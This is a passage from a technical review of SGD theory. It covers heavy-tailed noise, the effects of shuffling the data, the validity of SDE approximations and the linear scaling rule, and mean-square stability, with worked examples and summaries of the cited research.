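p_next = (1 − ηu²m)p + ηu²q,

where m is the batch average of x² and q is the batch average of xε. The usual noise model has only the additive term in q and replaces the random factor 1 − ηu²m by its average, 1 − ηu².

Suppose u = 3, η = 0.1, B = 1 and x is a standard Gaussian variable. GD would multiply the error by 0.1 at every step and converge almost at once. SGD instead multiplies it by 1 − 0.9x², which is larger than 1 in size whenever |x| exceeds 1.49, or in about 14% of draws. The probability of n such draws in a row shrinks exponentially with n, while the error they produce grows exponentially with n, and together these give a power law for the size of the error.

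Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, proved this for linear regression in any dimension. In one dimension, if the average of ln|1 − ηu²m| is negative, so that errors shrink in a typical run, the index is the positive α at which the average of |1 − ηu²m|^α equals 1. For the numbers above, α is about 1.3, so p has infinite variance. Larger batches make m less variable. With Gaussian x, the variance of p is finite when ηu² is below 2B/(B + 2), which is 0.67 for B = 1 and 1.88 for B = 32. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues also showed that for Gaussian inputs in general, the tails get heavier as the step size or the curvature rises or the batch shrinks.

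Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, extended the mechanism to other losses and to optimisers such as Adam. Roughly, they require that the random update contracts distances on average but sometimes expands them, even far from the solution. These conditions allow some non-convex losses in principle, but Lehman Pavasovic, Durmus and Simsekli (2023), in *Approximate Heavy Tails in Offline (Multi-Pass) Stochastic Gradient Descent*, knew of no popular non-convex problem in machine learning that meets a comparable set of conditions.

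Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues also assumed that SGD has an endless supply of examples and uses each one once. A finite training set has a largest value of x², and if ηu² times that value is below 2, no example can make the error grow and p stays bounded. With a larger step, a power law is possible again. This agrees with Hodgkinson and Mahoney, who find light tails in linear regression only when the inputs have limited range and the step size is small enough.

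Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues therefore asked how close a finite training set comes to the power law. For quadratic and some strongly convex losses, they proved that the probability that the parameter vector's size exceeds t lies between two multiples of t^(−α), up to an error proportional to W/t. W is the distance between the training set and the distribution that produced it, so it shrinks as the data grow. For α above 1, W/t eventually exceeds t^(−α), so the theorem describes a middle range of sizes, not the extreme tail. In their experiments on a 100-parameter regression and a three-layer network trained on MNIST, larger training sets led to more parameter vectors far from the bulk.

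### Evidence for and against heavy tails in trained networks

Most measurements on neural networks are of gradients, not parameters, and they are of two kinds. Some look at how the millions of coordinates of a single minibatch gradient are distributed. Others follow a single coordinate over many minibatches. Only the second kind shows how random sampling affects a parameter.

Xie and colleagues argue that early reports of heavy-tailed noise rest on the first measurement, which pools the coordinates of one gradient. They froze the weights of LeNet and drew 5,000 minibatches of 100 examples. With CIFAR-10 images and random weights, the coordinates of one gradient passed a statistical test for a power law in 81.8% of the minibatches and for a Gaussian in 0.3%. When they followed each coordinate across minibatches, 66.8% of the 62,006 parameters passed the test for a Gaussian and none passed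 for a power law. The uneven spectrum of Σ explains the difference, because Gaussian variables with very different variances look heavy-tailed when pooled.

These tests do not show that minibatch noise is Gaussian. A third of the parameters failed the Gaussian test, and the pass rate stayed well short of 95% even with batches of 1,000. The tests also cannot confirm or rule out the mechanism of Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, which requires random factors to accumulate in the weights, because the weights were frozen. The parameters could be heavy-tailed even if the gradients at each fixed point look Gaussian.

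Minibatch noise may be different in language models. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, describe heavy-tailed gradients as common in language modelling and noise in image tasks as more concentrated. They attribute the difference to Zipf's law, by which a few words are very common and most are rare. To see how rare words could produce heavy tails, suppose a parameter gets a nonzero gradient, always of the same size, from one example in 1,000. The fourth moment of its noise is then about 1,000 times the squared variance, whereas for a Gaussian the ratio is 3. Averaging over 100 examples lowers the ratio only to about 13.

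Yu and colleagues assume only that the noise has a finite p-th moment for some p between 1 and 2, and they let that moment grow with the gradient. A constant bound on the moment can fail even for linear regression. Under such assumptions, the number of steps guaranteed to be enough to reach a gradient of size ε grows like ε to the power −(3p − 2)/(p − 1). This is ε⁻⁴ for p = 2, where the variance is finite, ε⁻⁵ for p = 1.5 and ε⁻⁸ for p = 1.2. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) proves a matching lower bound for methods that use only noisy gradients of large weight matrices, so these methods can't avoid the extra steps in the worst case if the noise is this heavy-tailed.

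Strictly, however, the noise in a training run cannot have infinite variance, because a finite dataset has only finitely many possible minibatch gradients at fixed parameter values, so every moment is finite. *On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling* (2026) proves the stronger result that, when an algorithm samples from a fixed dataset, a bound on the p-th moment that holds for the whole run implies a bound on the variance. Heavy tails in trained networks are therefore an approximation that may hold over a range of noise sizes, and its usefulness depends on how often the noise reaches that range during training.

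### Cancellation within an epoch

Independence fails for the simpler reason that practitioners shuffle the data and use each example once per epoch. If the parameters stayed fixed during an epoch of M minibatches, the M minibatch gradients would average to exactly the full gradient, so the noise vectors ξ₁, …, ξ_M would sum to zero.

The correlation follows from this. The sum has zero variance, and its variance is also M copies of Σ plus M(M − 1) copies of the covariance between two different steps. Hence

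Cov(ξᵢ, ξⱼ) = −Σ/(M − 1) for two different steps of one epoch.

The noise in any two steps of the same epoch has correlation −1/(M − 1), where M is the number of steps in the epoch. With M = 2 the correlation is −1, so the second noise vector cancels the first. With M = 1,000 it is only about −0.001, but each step has this correlation with all 999 others, and together these correlations make the noise sum to zero over the epoch.

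How much of the noise cancels depends on the curvature. When M = 2, the noise moves the parameters by −ηξ at the first step and by +ηξ at the second. In a direction with curvature λ, the second step also multiplies the first displacement by 1 − ηλ, so η²λξ remains. In a flat direction, where λ = 0, the noise cancels completely. In a steep direction, where ηλ is close to 1, the gradient removes most of the first displacement, so there is little left for the second to cancel.

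Kühn and Rosenow calculated the effect of shuffling for any number M of steps per epoch, on a quadratic loss with noise that does not depend on the parameters. Let η be the learning rate, and let λ and s² be the curvature and noise variance along a direction. With independent noise and small steps, the parameter fluctuates with variance ηs²/(2λ), which grows without limit as the direction gets flatter. With shuffling, the path in a flat direction is a random walk that must return to its starting point at the end of each epoch, and its variance averages about η²s²M/6. The two expressions are equal at λ = 3/(ηM), so shuffling reduces the variance mainly in directions flatter than that. Momentum with coefficient β multiplies this crossover curvature by 1 − β.

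They tested the prediction on a LeNet with about 137,000 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with batches of 50 and momentum 0.9. They then recorded 20 more epochs (20,000 steps) at a fixed step size of 0.0007, along the 5,000 Hessian directions with the largest curvature. The measured correlations of the noise closely followed the formula, which gives a crossover curvature of about 0.43. Above it, the parameter variance was roughly the same in every direction, as earlier theories with independent noise and Σ proportional to H had predicted. Below it, the variance fell roughly in proportion to the curvature, with a fitted exponent of 1.08 against a predicted 1. This smaller variance lowers the predicted fluctuation of the loss by 62% compared with equal variance in all 5,000 directions.

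The parameters were still drifting steadily, so Kühn and Rosenow subtracted the average drift before computing variances. Over longer periods the drift changes speed, which may make the variance in flat directions larger than predicted. The result applies to the end of training, when the parameters barely move within an epoch. A control run with the other sampling scheme gave considerably different results, which supports shuffling as the cause.

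### The drift that shuffling adds

Shuffling also changes the average path, because the parameters do move during an epoch. Expand an epoch of SGD around its starting point. With gradients and Hessians evaluated there, the total displacement is

−η Σᵢ ∇L_Bᵢ + η² Σ_{i<j} H_Bⱼ ∇L_Bᵢ + higher-order terms,

where Σᵢ denotes a sum over steps, and ∇L_Bᵢ and H_Bᵢ are the gradient and Hessian of the i-th minibatch loss. The first sum is M times the full gradient for every shuffle, so it contains no noise. The second appears because step j uses a gradient that step i has already changed.

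If the batches are independent, the average of H_Bⱼ∇L_Bᵢ is H∇L, the same as for GD. If they come from one shuffle, the later Hessian and the earlier gradient are anti-correlated, by the same factor −1/(M − 1) as the noise. There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs of steps, so the average displacement gains the extra term

−(η²M/2) E[(H_B − H)(∇L_B − ∇L)] = −(η²M/4) ∇ tr Σ.

The two sides are equal because tr Σ is the average of ‖∇L_B − ∇L‖², and differentiating it gives twice the product on the left. An epoch lasts a time ηM, so adding a penalty of (η/4) tr Σ to the loss would produce this displacement under gradient flow. On average, shuffled SGD therefore drifts towards points where the minibatch gradients differ less.

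This small-step result comes from Smith and co-authors' *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. It requires c = ηM to be small compared with 1/λ for every Hessian eigenvalue λ. Beneventano calculated c for a range of image classifiers. The lowest value was 0.004, for a residual network on CIFAR-100 with batches of 4,096, and the highest was 470, for ResNet-152 on ImageNet with batches of 256. At c = 470, the small-step result applies only to directions with curvature well below 0.002. Most of these models also use momentum of 0.9, which makes the effective c ten times larger.

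Beneventano's theorem removes this restriction. It assumes that the loss has three derivatives and that c times the gradient is small, so that the parameters move little in one epoch. It makes no assumption about the architecture and allows the eigenvalues of H to range from slightly negative, about −1/c, to slightly above 2/η. On average, one epoch of shuffled SGD then differs from the same number of steps of GD, or of SGD with independent batches, by an additional step on a penalty. At a stationary point, where the full gradient is zero, the penalty is a weighted trace of the covariance of the example gradients.

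The weights in the penalty depend on the curvature. For noise along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λⱼ that pushes the parameters along another with eigenvalue λᵢ, the weight is c/4 if cλᵢ and cλⱼ are both small, which recovers the result of Smith and co-authors. If only one of them is large, the weight falls to about 1/(2λ), where λ is the larger eigenvalue. With c = 78, the top of Beneventano's range for a DenseNet on CIFAR, and λ = 1, that is about 3% of the small-step value. Steep directions suppress both the penalty and the cancellation of noise, because the displacement from one step dies out before the later step. Beneventano concludes that shuffled SGD follows SGD with independent batches along steep directions and reduces the gradient variance along flat ones. The weights can become very large along directions of negative curvature, which is how the drift helps SGD leave saddles.

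Beneventano trained a small ReLU network on artificial data with GD until it stopped at a spurious local minimum, then continued with SGD, either shuffling the data or sampling with replacement. Both versions of SGD reached a global minimum, but the shuffled one got there faster and with much smaller oscillations.

### Drift and spread in the two-parameter network

*A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) claims that SGD with independent draws also penalises the gradient variance. In Beneventano's theorem, independent draws produce no drift towards lower gradient variance. The two-parameter network shows how both claims can hold.

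Suppose the model uvx is trained on two examples, both with x = 1, whose labels are 2 and 0, with one example per step. The average loss is ½(uv − 1)² + ½, and at a minimum the prediction errors r are 1 and −1. One shuffled epoch starting at a minimum moves the parameters, on average over the two possible orderings of the examples, by −η²(u, v) to second order in η. The formula −(η²M/4)∇ tr Σ gives the same result, since tr Σ = u² + v² and M = 2. If the two examples are drawn independently instead, the average position does not move to second order, but individual runs spread out across the valley.

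Under both schemes, each step multiplies the imbalance u² − v² by 1 − η²r², so to second order both reduce it by a fraction 2η². With shuffling, this reduction comes from a shift in the average position. With independent draws, it first appears as spread between runs, and the slope of the valley later brings each run back to the curve of minima at a flatter point.

At larger step sizes, shuffling reduces the imbalance faster than independent sampling. With η = 0.1, starting from (2, 0.5), two shuffled steps reduce it by 3.0% on average and two independent steps by 2.2%. Shuffling is faster because its second step always uses the other label, whose error the first step has just increased. Beneventano simulated the same kind of network and also found that both schemes approached the flattest minimum, with shuffling faster and less variable.

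### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem keeps only terms with a single power of the minibatch gradients, and in long epochs the neglected terms can dominate. In the two-parameter network with label noise, all the noise lies along the steep direction, where the curvature is S = u² + v². The drift that shuffling causes along the curve of minima is therefore only about 2/(cS) of its small-step value, where c = ηM. With η = 0.1, M = 1,000 and S = 4, this fraction is 0.5%.

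The imbalance still falls by a fraction of about η²σ²/B per step, but almost all of the decrease now comes from fluctuations across the valley. Whether or not the batches are independent, these fluctuations push the parameters towards lower sharpness in the same way as the oscillation of GD does at the edge of stability. Beneventano notes that the leading drift of SGD with independent batches falls within the error of his analysis.

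When the network fits every example, the minibatch gradients vanish at the minima, so the neglected terms matter less. With label noise, these gradients never vanish, and the requirement that the parameters move little in an epoch becomes harder to meet as c grows.

The theorem also describes the average over shuffles, not the spread of individual runs, and it covers one epoch at a time. Smith and co-authors could say that SGD follows a gradient flow on a modified loss, but Beneventano's penalty depends on the path, and in general SGD may not minimise any fixed function. The theorem therefore does not identify the minimum that SGD reaches. The formula also has a minor gap, because its factor 1/(B − 1) is undefined for a single example per step, although the two-example calculation shows a finite drift in that case.

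The theorem covers only SGD without momentum. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026) finds that momentum adds another penalty on the variance of the minibatch gradient, with a coefficient of about ηβ/(2(1 − β²)). For β = 0.9 that is about 2.4η, compared with η/4 for shuffling without momentum. Momentum carries the gradient of one batch into later steps, so it makes steps dependent no matter how SGD draws the batches.

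## When can a stochastic differential equation stand in for SGD?

The most common theory of SGD keeps the minibatch noise but lets time run continuously. It replaces the discrete updates with the stochastic differential equation (SDE)

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √η Σ(θ)^½ dW,

where k steps of SGD correspond to the time t = ηk. W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose changes over separate time intervals are independent and Gaussian, with a variance equal to the length of the interval. The factor √η gives the noise the right size. Over the time η of one step, W changes by a Gaussian vector with variance η in each direction, so the noise term has covariance η²Σ, the same as the minibatch noise in one SGD step.

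### What the approximation theorem says

The SDE cannot follow an individual run, because its noise has nothing to do with the minibatches that SGD happened to draw. It can only match averages over many runs. Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, make this precise with test functions g, such as the loss or the square of a parameter. Let θ_k be the parameters after k steps of SGD and Θ_t the solution of the SDE at time t. The SDE is a weak approximation of order α on a time horizon T if, for every g in a broad class, there is a constant C, independent of η, with

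|E g(θ_k) − E g(Θ_{ηk})| ≤ Cη^α for every step k up to T/η.

The test functions must be smooth and grow no faster than some power of ‖θ‖. They include all polynomials, so the means and variances of the parameters must agree to this accuracy too.

Li, Tai and E proved that the SDE is a weak approximation of order 1 on any finite horizon. The proof requires SGD to draw its batches independently and the gradient of every minibatch loss to be Lipschitz continuous, with a constant that may vary from batch to batch. It also requires the average loss to have three derivatives that grow no faster than a power of ‖θ‖. If the average loss has four such derivatives and the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is Lipschitz continuous, adding the finite-step correction (η/4)‖∇L‖² to the loss raises the order to 2.

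The proof compares SGD with the SDE one step at a time, using mixed runs that follow SGD for j steps and the SDE for the rest of the time. Mixed runs with consecutive values of j differ in a single step, so their averages differ by about η². Going from pure SGD to the pure SDE means replacing T/η steps, so the total error is about η.

The two-parameter network doesn't meet the conditions, because its gradient grows like the cube of the parameters. Li, Tai and E suggest altering the loss far from the origin, which they argue is harmless for typical losses because the gradients there point inwards and SGD never gets that far. But GD on this network can get far from the origin, as when it jumped from near (10, 0) to about (−50, 59) in three steps.

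The theorem also gives no value for C, which depends on the horizon, the number of parameters and the Lipschitz constants, so it cannot be used to determine whether a particular step size, such as 0.1, is small enough.

### Gradient flow has the same order

An SDE can be a first-order weak approximation of SGD even if its noise term is wrong. Order 1 only requires the averages over one step to agree up to errors of size η², and the covariance of the noise in one step, η²Σ, is already that small. The theorem therefore also holds for an SDE with a different smooth Σ, and for gradient flow, which has no noise.

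Ankirchner and Perko (2024), in *A Comparison of Continuous-Time Approximations to Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated the coefficient of η in the error of each approximation. For gradient flow, the coefficient is the sum of a finite-step part and a noise part. The SDE's noise term removes the noise part, leaving only the finite-step part. If the SDE instead uses a constant covariance, set to its value at the minimum, the coefficient is the finite-step part plus a term for the mismatch between that constant and the actual Σ.

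An SDE that models SGD's noise but not its finite steps can be less accurate than gradient flow, which models neither, because the two effects can have opposite signs and partly cancel. Take a parabola with curvature 1, a start at θ = 1 and gradient noise of variance s². Finite steps make SGD converge slightly faster than gradient flow, which lowers the average of θ² at time t = 1 by about 0.14η. Noise raises it by about 0.43ηs². Gradient flow therefore predicts this average better than the SDE does if s² is below 0.63. By t = 5 the finite-step effect has almost vanished, and gradient flow is better only if s² is below 0.0009. Since s² is proportional to 1/B, where B is the batch size, the batch size above which gradient flow is the better model is about 700 times larger at t = 5 than at t = 1.

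Ankirchner and Perko found the same pattern in linear regression with noisy labels. Gradient flow approximates SGD best when batches are large, but the longer SGD fluctuates around the minimum, the larger the batches must be. The SDE with position-dependent Σ is best for small batches, and the SDE with constant Σ is best in between. When the inputs are Gaussian, constant Σ is more accurate than position-dependent Σ. Position-dependent Σ has an advantage only when batches are small or the inputs often take extreme values.

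*Convergence rates and approximation results for SGD and its continuous-time counterpart* (Fontaine, De Bortoli and Durmus, 2020) compares the paths of SGD and the SDE, which is a stronger test than comparing averages. It constructs the Brownian path to follow the minibatch noise as closely as possible, then bounds the typical distance between the two paths on a finite horizon. With a constant step size η, this distance is at most of order ε√η + η, up to a logarithm, where ε measures how far the minibatch noise is from Gaussian. For gradient flow the distance is of order √η. The SDE is therefore guaranteed to be closer to SGD than gradient flow is only if the noise is nearly Gaussian, a condition that the heavy-tailed noise of some language models does not meet.

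As the batch size B grows, the noise becomes more Gaussian and ε shrinks like 1/B. A batch size of order 1/√η is then enough to make the SDE's error linear in η, whereas gradient flow needs a batch size of order 1/η. For η = 0.01, these batch sizes are 10 and 100, up to unknown constants. But this refinement assumes that there is some noise in every direction of parameter space, which is false at every point of the two-parameter network and in any network with more parameters than training examples.

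### Long runs

The theorems so far cover a fixed time T, and their constants may grow quickly with T. For an error bound to hold for all time, early discrepancies between SGD and the SDE need to fade. They fade when the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction, because gradient descent then pulls nearby paths together.

*Uniform-in-Time Weak Error Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithms via Diffusion Approximation* (2019) obtained error bounds that hold for runs of any length under local strong convexity, using a truncated series in η instead of the SDE's exact solution. Li and Wang (2022) proved such a bound for an SDE in *On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent*. The average loss must be strongly convex. The individual minibatch losses need not be, but far from the origin a gradient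 step on any of them must move the parameters back inwards. For a bounded set of starting points and small enough η, the error stays below Cη² at every step, however long the run. Their SDE includes the finite-step correction and has no noise outside a bounded region.

For non-convex losses, Li and Wang expect the approximation to hold only up to a time of order log(1/η). A logarithmic limit is to be expected because small discrepancies grow exponentially with time near a saddle.

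Many interesting effects of noise take much longer. In the two-parameter network with label noise, SGD needs about 1/η² steps, or a time of 1/η, to reduce the imbalance u² − v² substantially. For η = 0.01 that time is 100, while log(1/η) is 4.6. Escaping from a local minimum takes a time exponential in 1/η. The SDE may still describe these effects well, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

### The exact variance on a parabola

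On a parabola with curvature h and independent gradient noise ξ of constant variance s², one can compare SGD and the SDE exactly. Each step of SGD gives θ_next = (1 − ηh)θ − ηξ. The variance V of θ therefore changes to (1 − ηh)²V + η²s², and setting this equal to V gives the variance at which the fluctuations settle:

V = ηs² / (h(2 − ηh)).

Under the SDE, the pull towards the minimum reduces the variance V at the rate 2hV, and the noise adds to it at the rate ηs². The two rates balance when V = ηs²/(2h). SGD's exact stationary variance is larger by a factor of 2/(2 − ηh).

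| ηh | Exact variance ÷ SDE variance | Exact variance ÷ variance of the second-order SDE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.9 | 20 | 39 |

Suppose SGD with learning rate η minimises a quadratic loss with curvature h and its minimum at zero, and the gradient noise ξ has variance s². At ηh = 1, each step lands at −ηξ wherever it started, so the variance of the iterates is η²s². The SDE predicts half that. Above ηh = 2, SGD diverges, but the SDE still predicts a finite variance.

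The last column is for the SDE with the correction (η/4)‖∇L‖², which here raises the curvature in the drift from h to h(1 + ηh/2) and so lowers the variance to ηs²/(h(2 + ηh)). The more accurate SDE therefore has a long-run variance further from SGD's than the simpler one does. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because both errors are of order η² and the theorem doesn't determine which constant is smaller.

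Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived the exact variance for any number of parameters, with and without momentum. Their derivation allows non-Gaussian noise as long as its covariance is finite, and their formula agreed with experiments much better than the continuous-time one. If Σ = aH, with a constant, the SDE predicts the same variance, ηa/2, in every direction. The exact variance along a direction of curvature λ is ηa/(2 − ηλ), so SGD fluctuates more in steep directions.

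The same factor appears in the two-parameter network. With inputs x = ±1 and label noise, the SDE's decay rate for the imbalance u² − v² leaves out the fluctuations of uv. For small noise, these fluctuations multiply the rate by 2/(2 − ηS), where S is the sharpness. With η = 0.1, this factor is 1.66 at sharpness 7.94, where GD converged in the earlier example, and 1.11 at the flattest minimum, which agrees with Hofmann's 1/(1 − η). The SDE therefore underestimates how fast SGD moves towards flatter minima, and the error is largest at the sharpest minima.

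Several SDEs can satisfy the same approximation theorem and still behave differently. *On the Interaction of Batch Noise, Adaptivity, and Compression, under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2025) proves that three different SDEs are all weak approximations of SGD. On a parabola, the two classical SDEs converge for every step size. The third, which the paper introduces, converges only up to a certain step size, which is consistent with the discrete updates.

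When the learning rate η times the curvature is small, it matters little whether one uses the SDE or the exact SGD recursion. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports almost identical final losses from the SDE, the exact recursion and direct simulation, in a model whose loss is a sum of parabolas, one for each parameter.

### Shrinking the step but keeping the equation

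Neural networks have no exact formula to compare with, and simulating the SDE directly is too expensive, because every small time step needs the full gradient and the noise covariance over the whole dataset. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, found a cheaper way. Their algorithm, stochastic variance amplified gradient (SVAG), replaces each step of SGD with l steps of size η/l. Smaller steps alone would weaken the noise, so SVAG also amplifies it. At each step it draws two independent minibatches with gradients g₁ and g₂ and uses

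g = ½(1 + c)g₁ + ½(1 − c)g₂, where c = √(2l − 1).

The two weights add up to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged. Their squares add up to l, so the covariance becomes lΣ. One step of size η/l then adds noise with covariance η²Σ/l, and l steps add η²Σ, the same as one step of SGD. SVAG is ordinary SGD when l = 1, and it corresponds to the same SDE for every l. Li, Malladi and Arora proved that its weak error relative to the SDE is at most C/l, for any fixed η. If training results barely change as l grows, the SDE is a good model of SGD for those results.

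On the parabola, the variance under SVAG is ηs²/(h(2 − ηh/l)). At ηh = 1.9, this is 20 times the SDE's value for l = 1, 1.9 times for l = 2 and 1.03 times for l = 32. So a failure of the SDE should be visible even for small l.

They trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, with l from 1 to 32. With B = 128 and η = 0.8, the validation accuracy followed nearly the same curve for every l, so the SDE matched SGD. With B = 1,024 and η = 6.4, the curves converged as l grew, but to a limit that differed from SGD's curve. Both set-ups have the same SDE because the ratio η/B is the same. SGD's accuracy got worse with the larger batch, while the SDE's stayed good.

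The theorem doesn't strictly apply to accuracy, because accuracy is not a smooth function of the parameters. Matching accuracy also doesn't show that the parameters have the same distribution, because the fluctuations along a few steep directions could differ without much effect on accuracy.

The SDE also replaces the minibatch noise with Gaussian noise. To test this change alone, Li, Malladi and Arora kept the finite steps of SGD and replaced its noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance. The test accuracy was 89.3%, against 89.4% for SGD with batches of 125 and 75.5% for full-batch GD. On this task, the accuracy hardly depended on features of the noise other than its covariance.

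### The linear scaling rule

Practitioners who increase the batch size B to spread training over more processors need to know how to change the step size η. The linear scaling rule multiplies η by the same factor as B and keeps the number of epochs fixed. The rule follows from the SDE because Σ is proportional to 1/B, so ηΣ depends on η and B only through the ratio η/B. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that physicists treat this ratio as a temperature.

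On the parabola, the rule of scaling η in proportion to B fails once η is large enough. Raising ηh from 0.1 to 1.6 and B from 32 to 512 leaves the SDE's variance unchanged, but SGD's exact variance grows 4.75-fold. If η and B double again, ηh is 3.2 and SGD diverges.

Li, Malladi and Arora worked out when the rule breaks for networks with normalisation layers, whose output does not change when one multiplies the weights by a positive constant. The gradient of the loss is then perpendicular to the weights, so every step lengthens the weight vector. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a fraction ηω per step, counteracts this until the squared length settles at some value R. Let G be the average of ‖∇L‖² in this equilibrium, and N the average of tr Σ. For small ηω, the balance is

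2ωR = η(G + N) for SGD, and 2ωR = ηN for the SDE.

The SDE leaves out G because the average gradient causes lengthening only when steps are finite. For the same reason, the SDE for the two-parameter network leaves out the square of the mean error.

The equilibria of SGD and the SDE count as close if R, G and N each agree within a factor of C. The balance equations then imply that (G + N)/N is at most C². For C = √2, which worked well in the experiments, the SDE fails if the full gradient is stronger than the noise (G > N).

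A similar argument shows that the linear scaling rule fails if the scaling factor exceeds C²(1 + N/G), where N and G come from a single run with a small batch. For example, if N is three times G at B = 128, the rule fails above B = 1,024. On residual networks and a VGG network, the predicted batch sizes were close to those at which the test error rose more than 20% above its lowest value. The theory proves only that exceeding the threshold is sufficient for failure, but in these experiments it was nearly necessary as well.

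The linear scaling rule can also hold when the SDE is wrong. Suppose the gradient on each example is Poisson with mean 1, wherever the parameter is. If SGD takes steps of size ηB on batches of B examples, then after n examples it has moved by −η times a Poisson variable with mean n. This is true for any B, so the rule is exact. The SDE has the right mean and variance, but its movement is Gaussian. With B = 1, SGD has not moved after one example in 37% of runs, whereas the SDE has almost surely moved. So an experiment in which the rule works is weak evidence for the SDE.

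The SDE also does not show how many steps SGD takes. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) warns that a scaling rule taken from the SDE alone can mislead. Scaling η and B by a factor κ leaves the SDE unchanged but makes SGD move κ times faster per step. The paper derives this speedup from a bound on the loss rather than from the SDE.

Adaptive optimisers need a different scaling rule. RMSprop, for example, divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. In *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) consider a constant average gradient ḡ and noise of standard deviation s, much larger than ḡ. The estimate is then about s, so k steps move the parameter by −kηḡ/s on average, with variance kη². To keep this mean and variance fixed when s changes, η must be proportional to 1/s and k to 1/η². Since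 s is proportional to 1/√B, the step size must grow like √B, while the number of epochs stays fixed. If the batch size quadruples, the step size should therefore double for RMSprop or Adam but quadruple for SGD.

Malladi and colleagues proved that their SDEs for RMSprop and Adam are first-order weak approximations, under conditions that rule out heavy-tailed noise. They also showed that no SDE approximation exists if the noise is weak compared with the gradient. An adapted version of SVAG gave results close to those of the original optimisers in many vision and language tasks.

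Later work has continued to support SDEs as practical models. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) cites experiments in which SDEs closely follow their optimisers on fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and on vision transformers. The paper accepts that the approximation can fail at large η but expects little benefit from higher-order equations. The parabola example supports that expectation, because the second-order equation gets the variance more wrong than the first-order one. But it also means that adding terms does not fix the approximation at large steps, as Schmid and Murray point out.

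### A noise path that repeats every epoch

Brownian motion has independent increments, so the usual SDE treats every batch as fresh data. When SGD samples without replacement, the noise cancels over each epoch, and later epochs reuse the same examples. *Towards Continuous-Time Approximations for Stochastic Gradient Descent without Replacement* (Perko, 2025) replaces Brownian motion with "epoched Brownian motion", whose increments also cancel over each epoch.

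Let c = ηM be the duration of an epoch of M steps. An epoched Brownian motion is a steady drift, whose random rate is the same in every epoch, plus one Brownian bridge per epoch. A Brownian bridge is a random path that starts and ends at zero. How the bridges are related depends on how the data are shuffled. If the data keep the same order in every epoch, the same bridge repeats. If SGD reshuffles them each epoch, the bridges are independent. If every second epoch reverses the order of the epoch before, its bridge is the previous one run backwards with its sign changed.

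The steady drift appears because Perko measures the noise relative to the loss on the population the training examples come from. The training set is a finite sample, so its average gradient differs from the population's by the same amount in every epoch. Measuring the noise relative to the training loss L removes the drift and leaves only the bridges.

A Brownian bridge of duration c has variance t(c − t)/c at time t, which averages c/6 over the epoch. Multiplying by the noise strength ηs² and setting c = ηM gives η²s²M/6, the same variance that Kühn and Rosenow calculated from the discrete theory for shuffled SGD along a flat direction.

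Perko proved that the solution of the new equation converges almost surely if the loss is strongly convex with a Lipschitz gradient and a Hessian that varies smoothly enough, and the step size decays like 1/(1 + t)^p with p between 0 and 1. The limit is random because it depends on the training set. In linear regression it has the same mean and covariance as the usual least-squares estimate from that set. The distance to the limit shrinks at least as fast as √(log t)/t^p if the data are reshuffled every epoch, and 1/t^p if they keep the same order. The bound for reshuffling is markedly better than earlier ones for SGD, and the bound for a fixed order matches them.

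These theorems are about the equation, and Perko calls its link to SGD heuristic. His doctoral thesis, *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025), leaves a rigorous approximation theory for future work. But it proves that random walks which reuse the same steps in a different order converge to epoched Brownian motion, so the noise path has a rigorous basis. No result comparable to the order-1 theorem yet connects the full equation to shuffled SGD, even for convex losses.

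The equation also assumes that the noise covariance is constant. It captures how shuffling cancels noise but misses the drift that shuffling adds to the average path, because that drift comes from changes in tr Σ.

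## When does SGD become unstable, with step size and noise acting together?

Adding noise of constant size to GD leaves its stability threshold at 2/η, but minibatch noise can change the threshold because the curvature of the loss varies between minibatches. A step size that works for the average loss may overshoot badly on the loss of the minibatch used to compute the step.

### Mean-square stability in one dimension

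Take one parameter θ and a minimum at zero that fits every example, so that every minibatch loss is a parabola with its minimum at zero. Let the curvature h_B of the minibatch loss have mean h and variance s² over the random draw of the batch. One step of SGD gives

θ_next = (1 − ηh_B)θ.

Squaring this and averaging over the draw gives

E[θ_next²] = ((1 − ηh)² + η²s²) θ².

The average squared distance from the minimum shrinks if the factor in front of θ² is below 1, which happens exactly when

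η(h² + s²) < 2h.

This condition is called mean-square stability. If every batch has the same curvature, s² is zero and the condition reduces to GD's threshold, ηh < 2. Any variation in curvature between batches lowers the limit. For independently drawn examples, s² is proportional to 1/B, so smaller batches have a lower limit. In linear regression with Gaussian inputs, s² is 2h²/B, which gives the earlier limit, ηh < 2B/(B + 2).

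With many parameters, the same calculation follows the matrix M of second moments of the displacement from the minimum. Each step replaces M with the average of (I − ηH_B)M(I − ηH_B) over minibatches, where H_B is the minibatch Hessian. SGD is mean-square stable if repeating this shrinks every initial M to zero. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2023) derives the exact threshold for quadratic losses. It also shows that the noise remaining at minima that do not fit every example does not affect stability.

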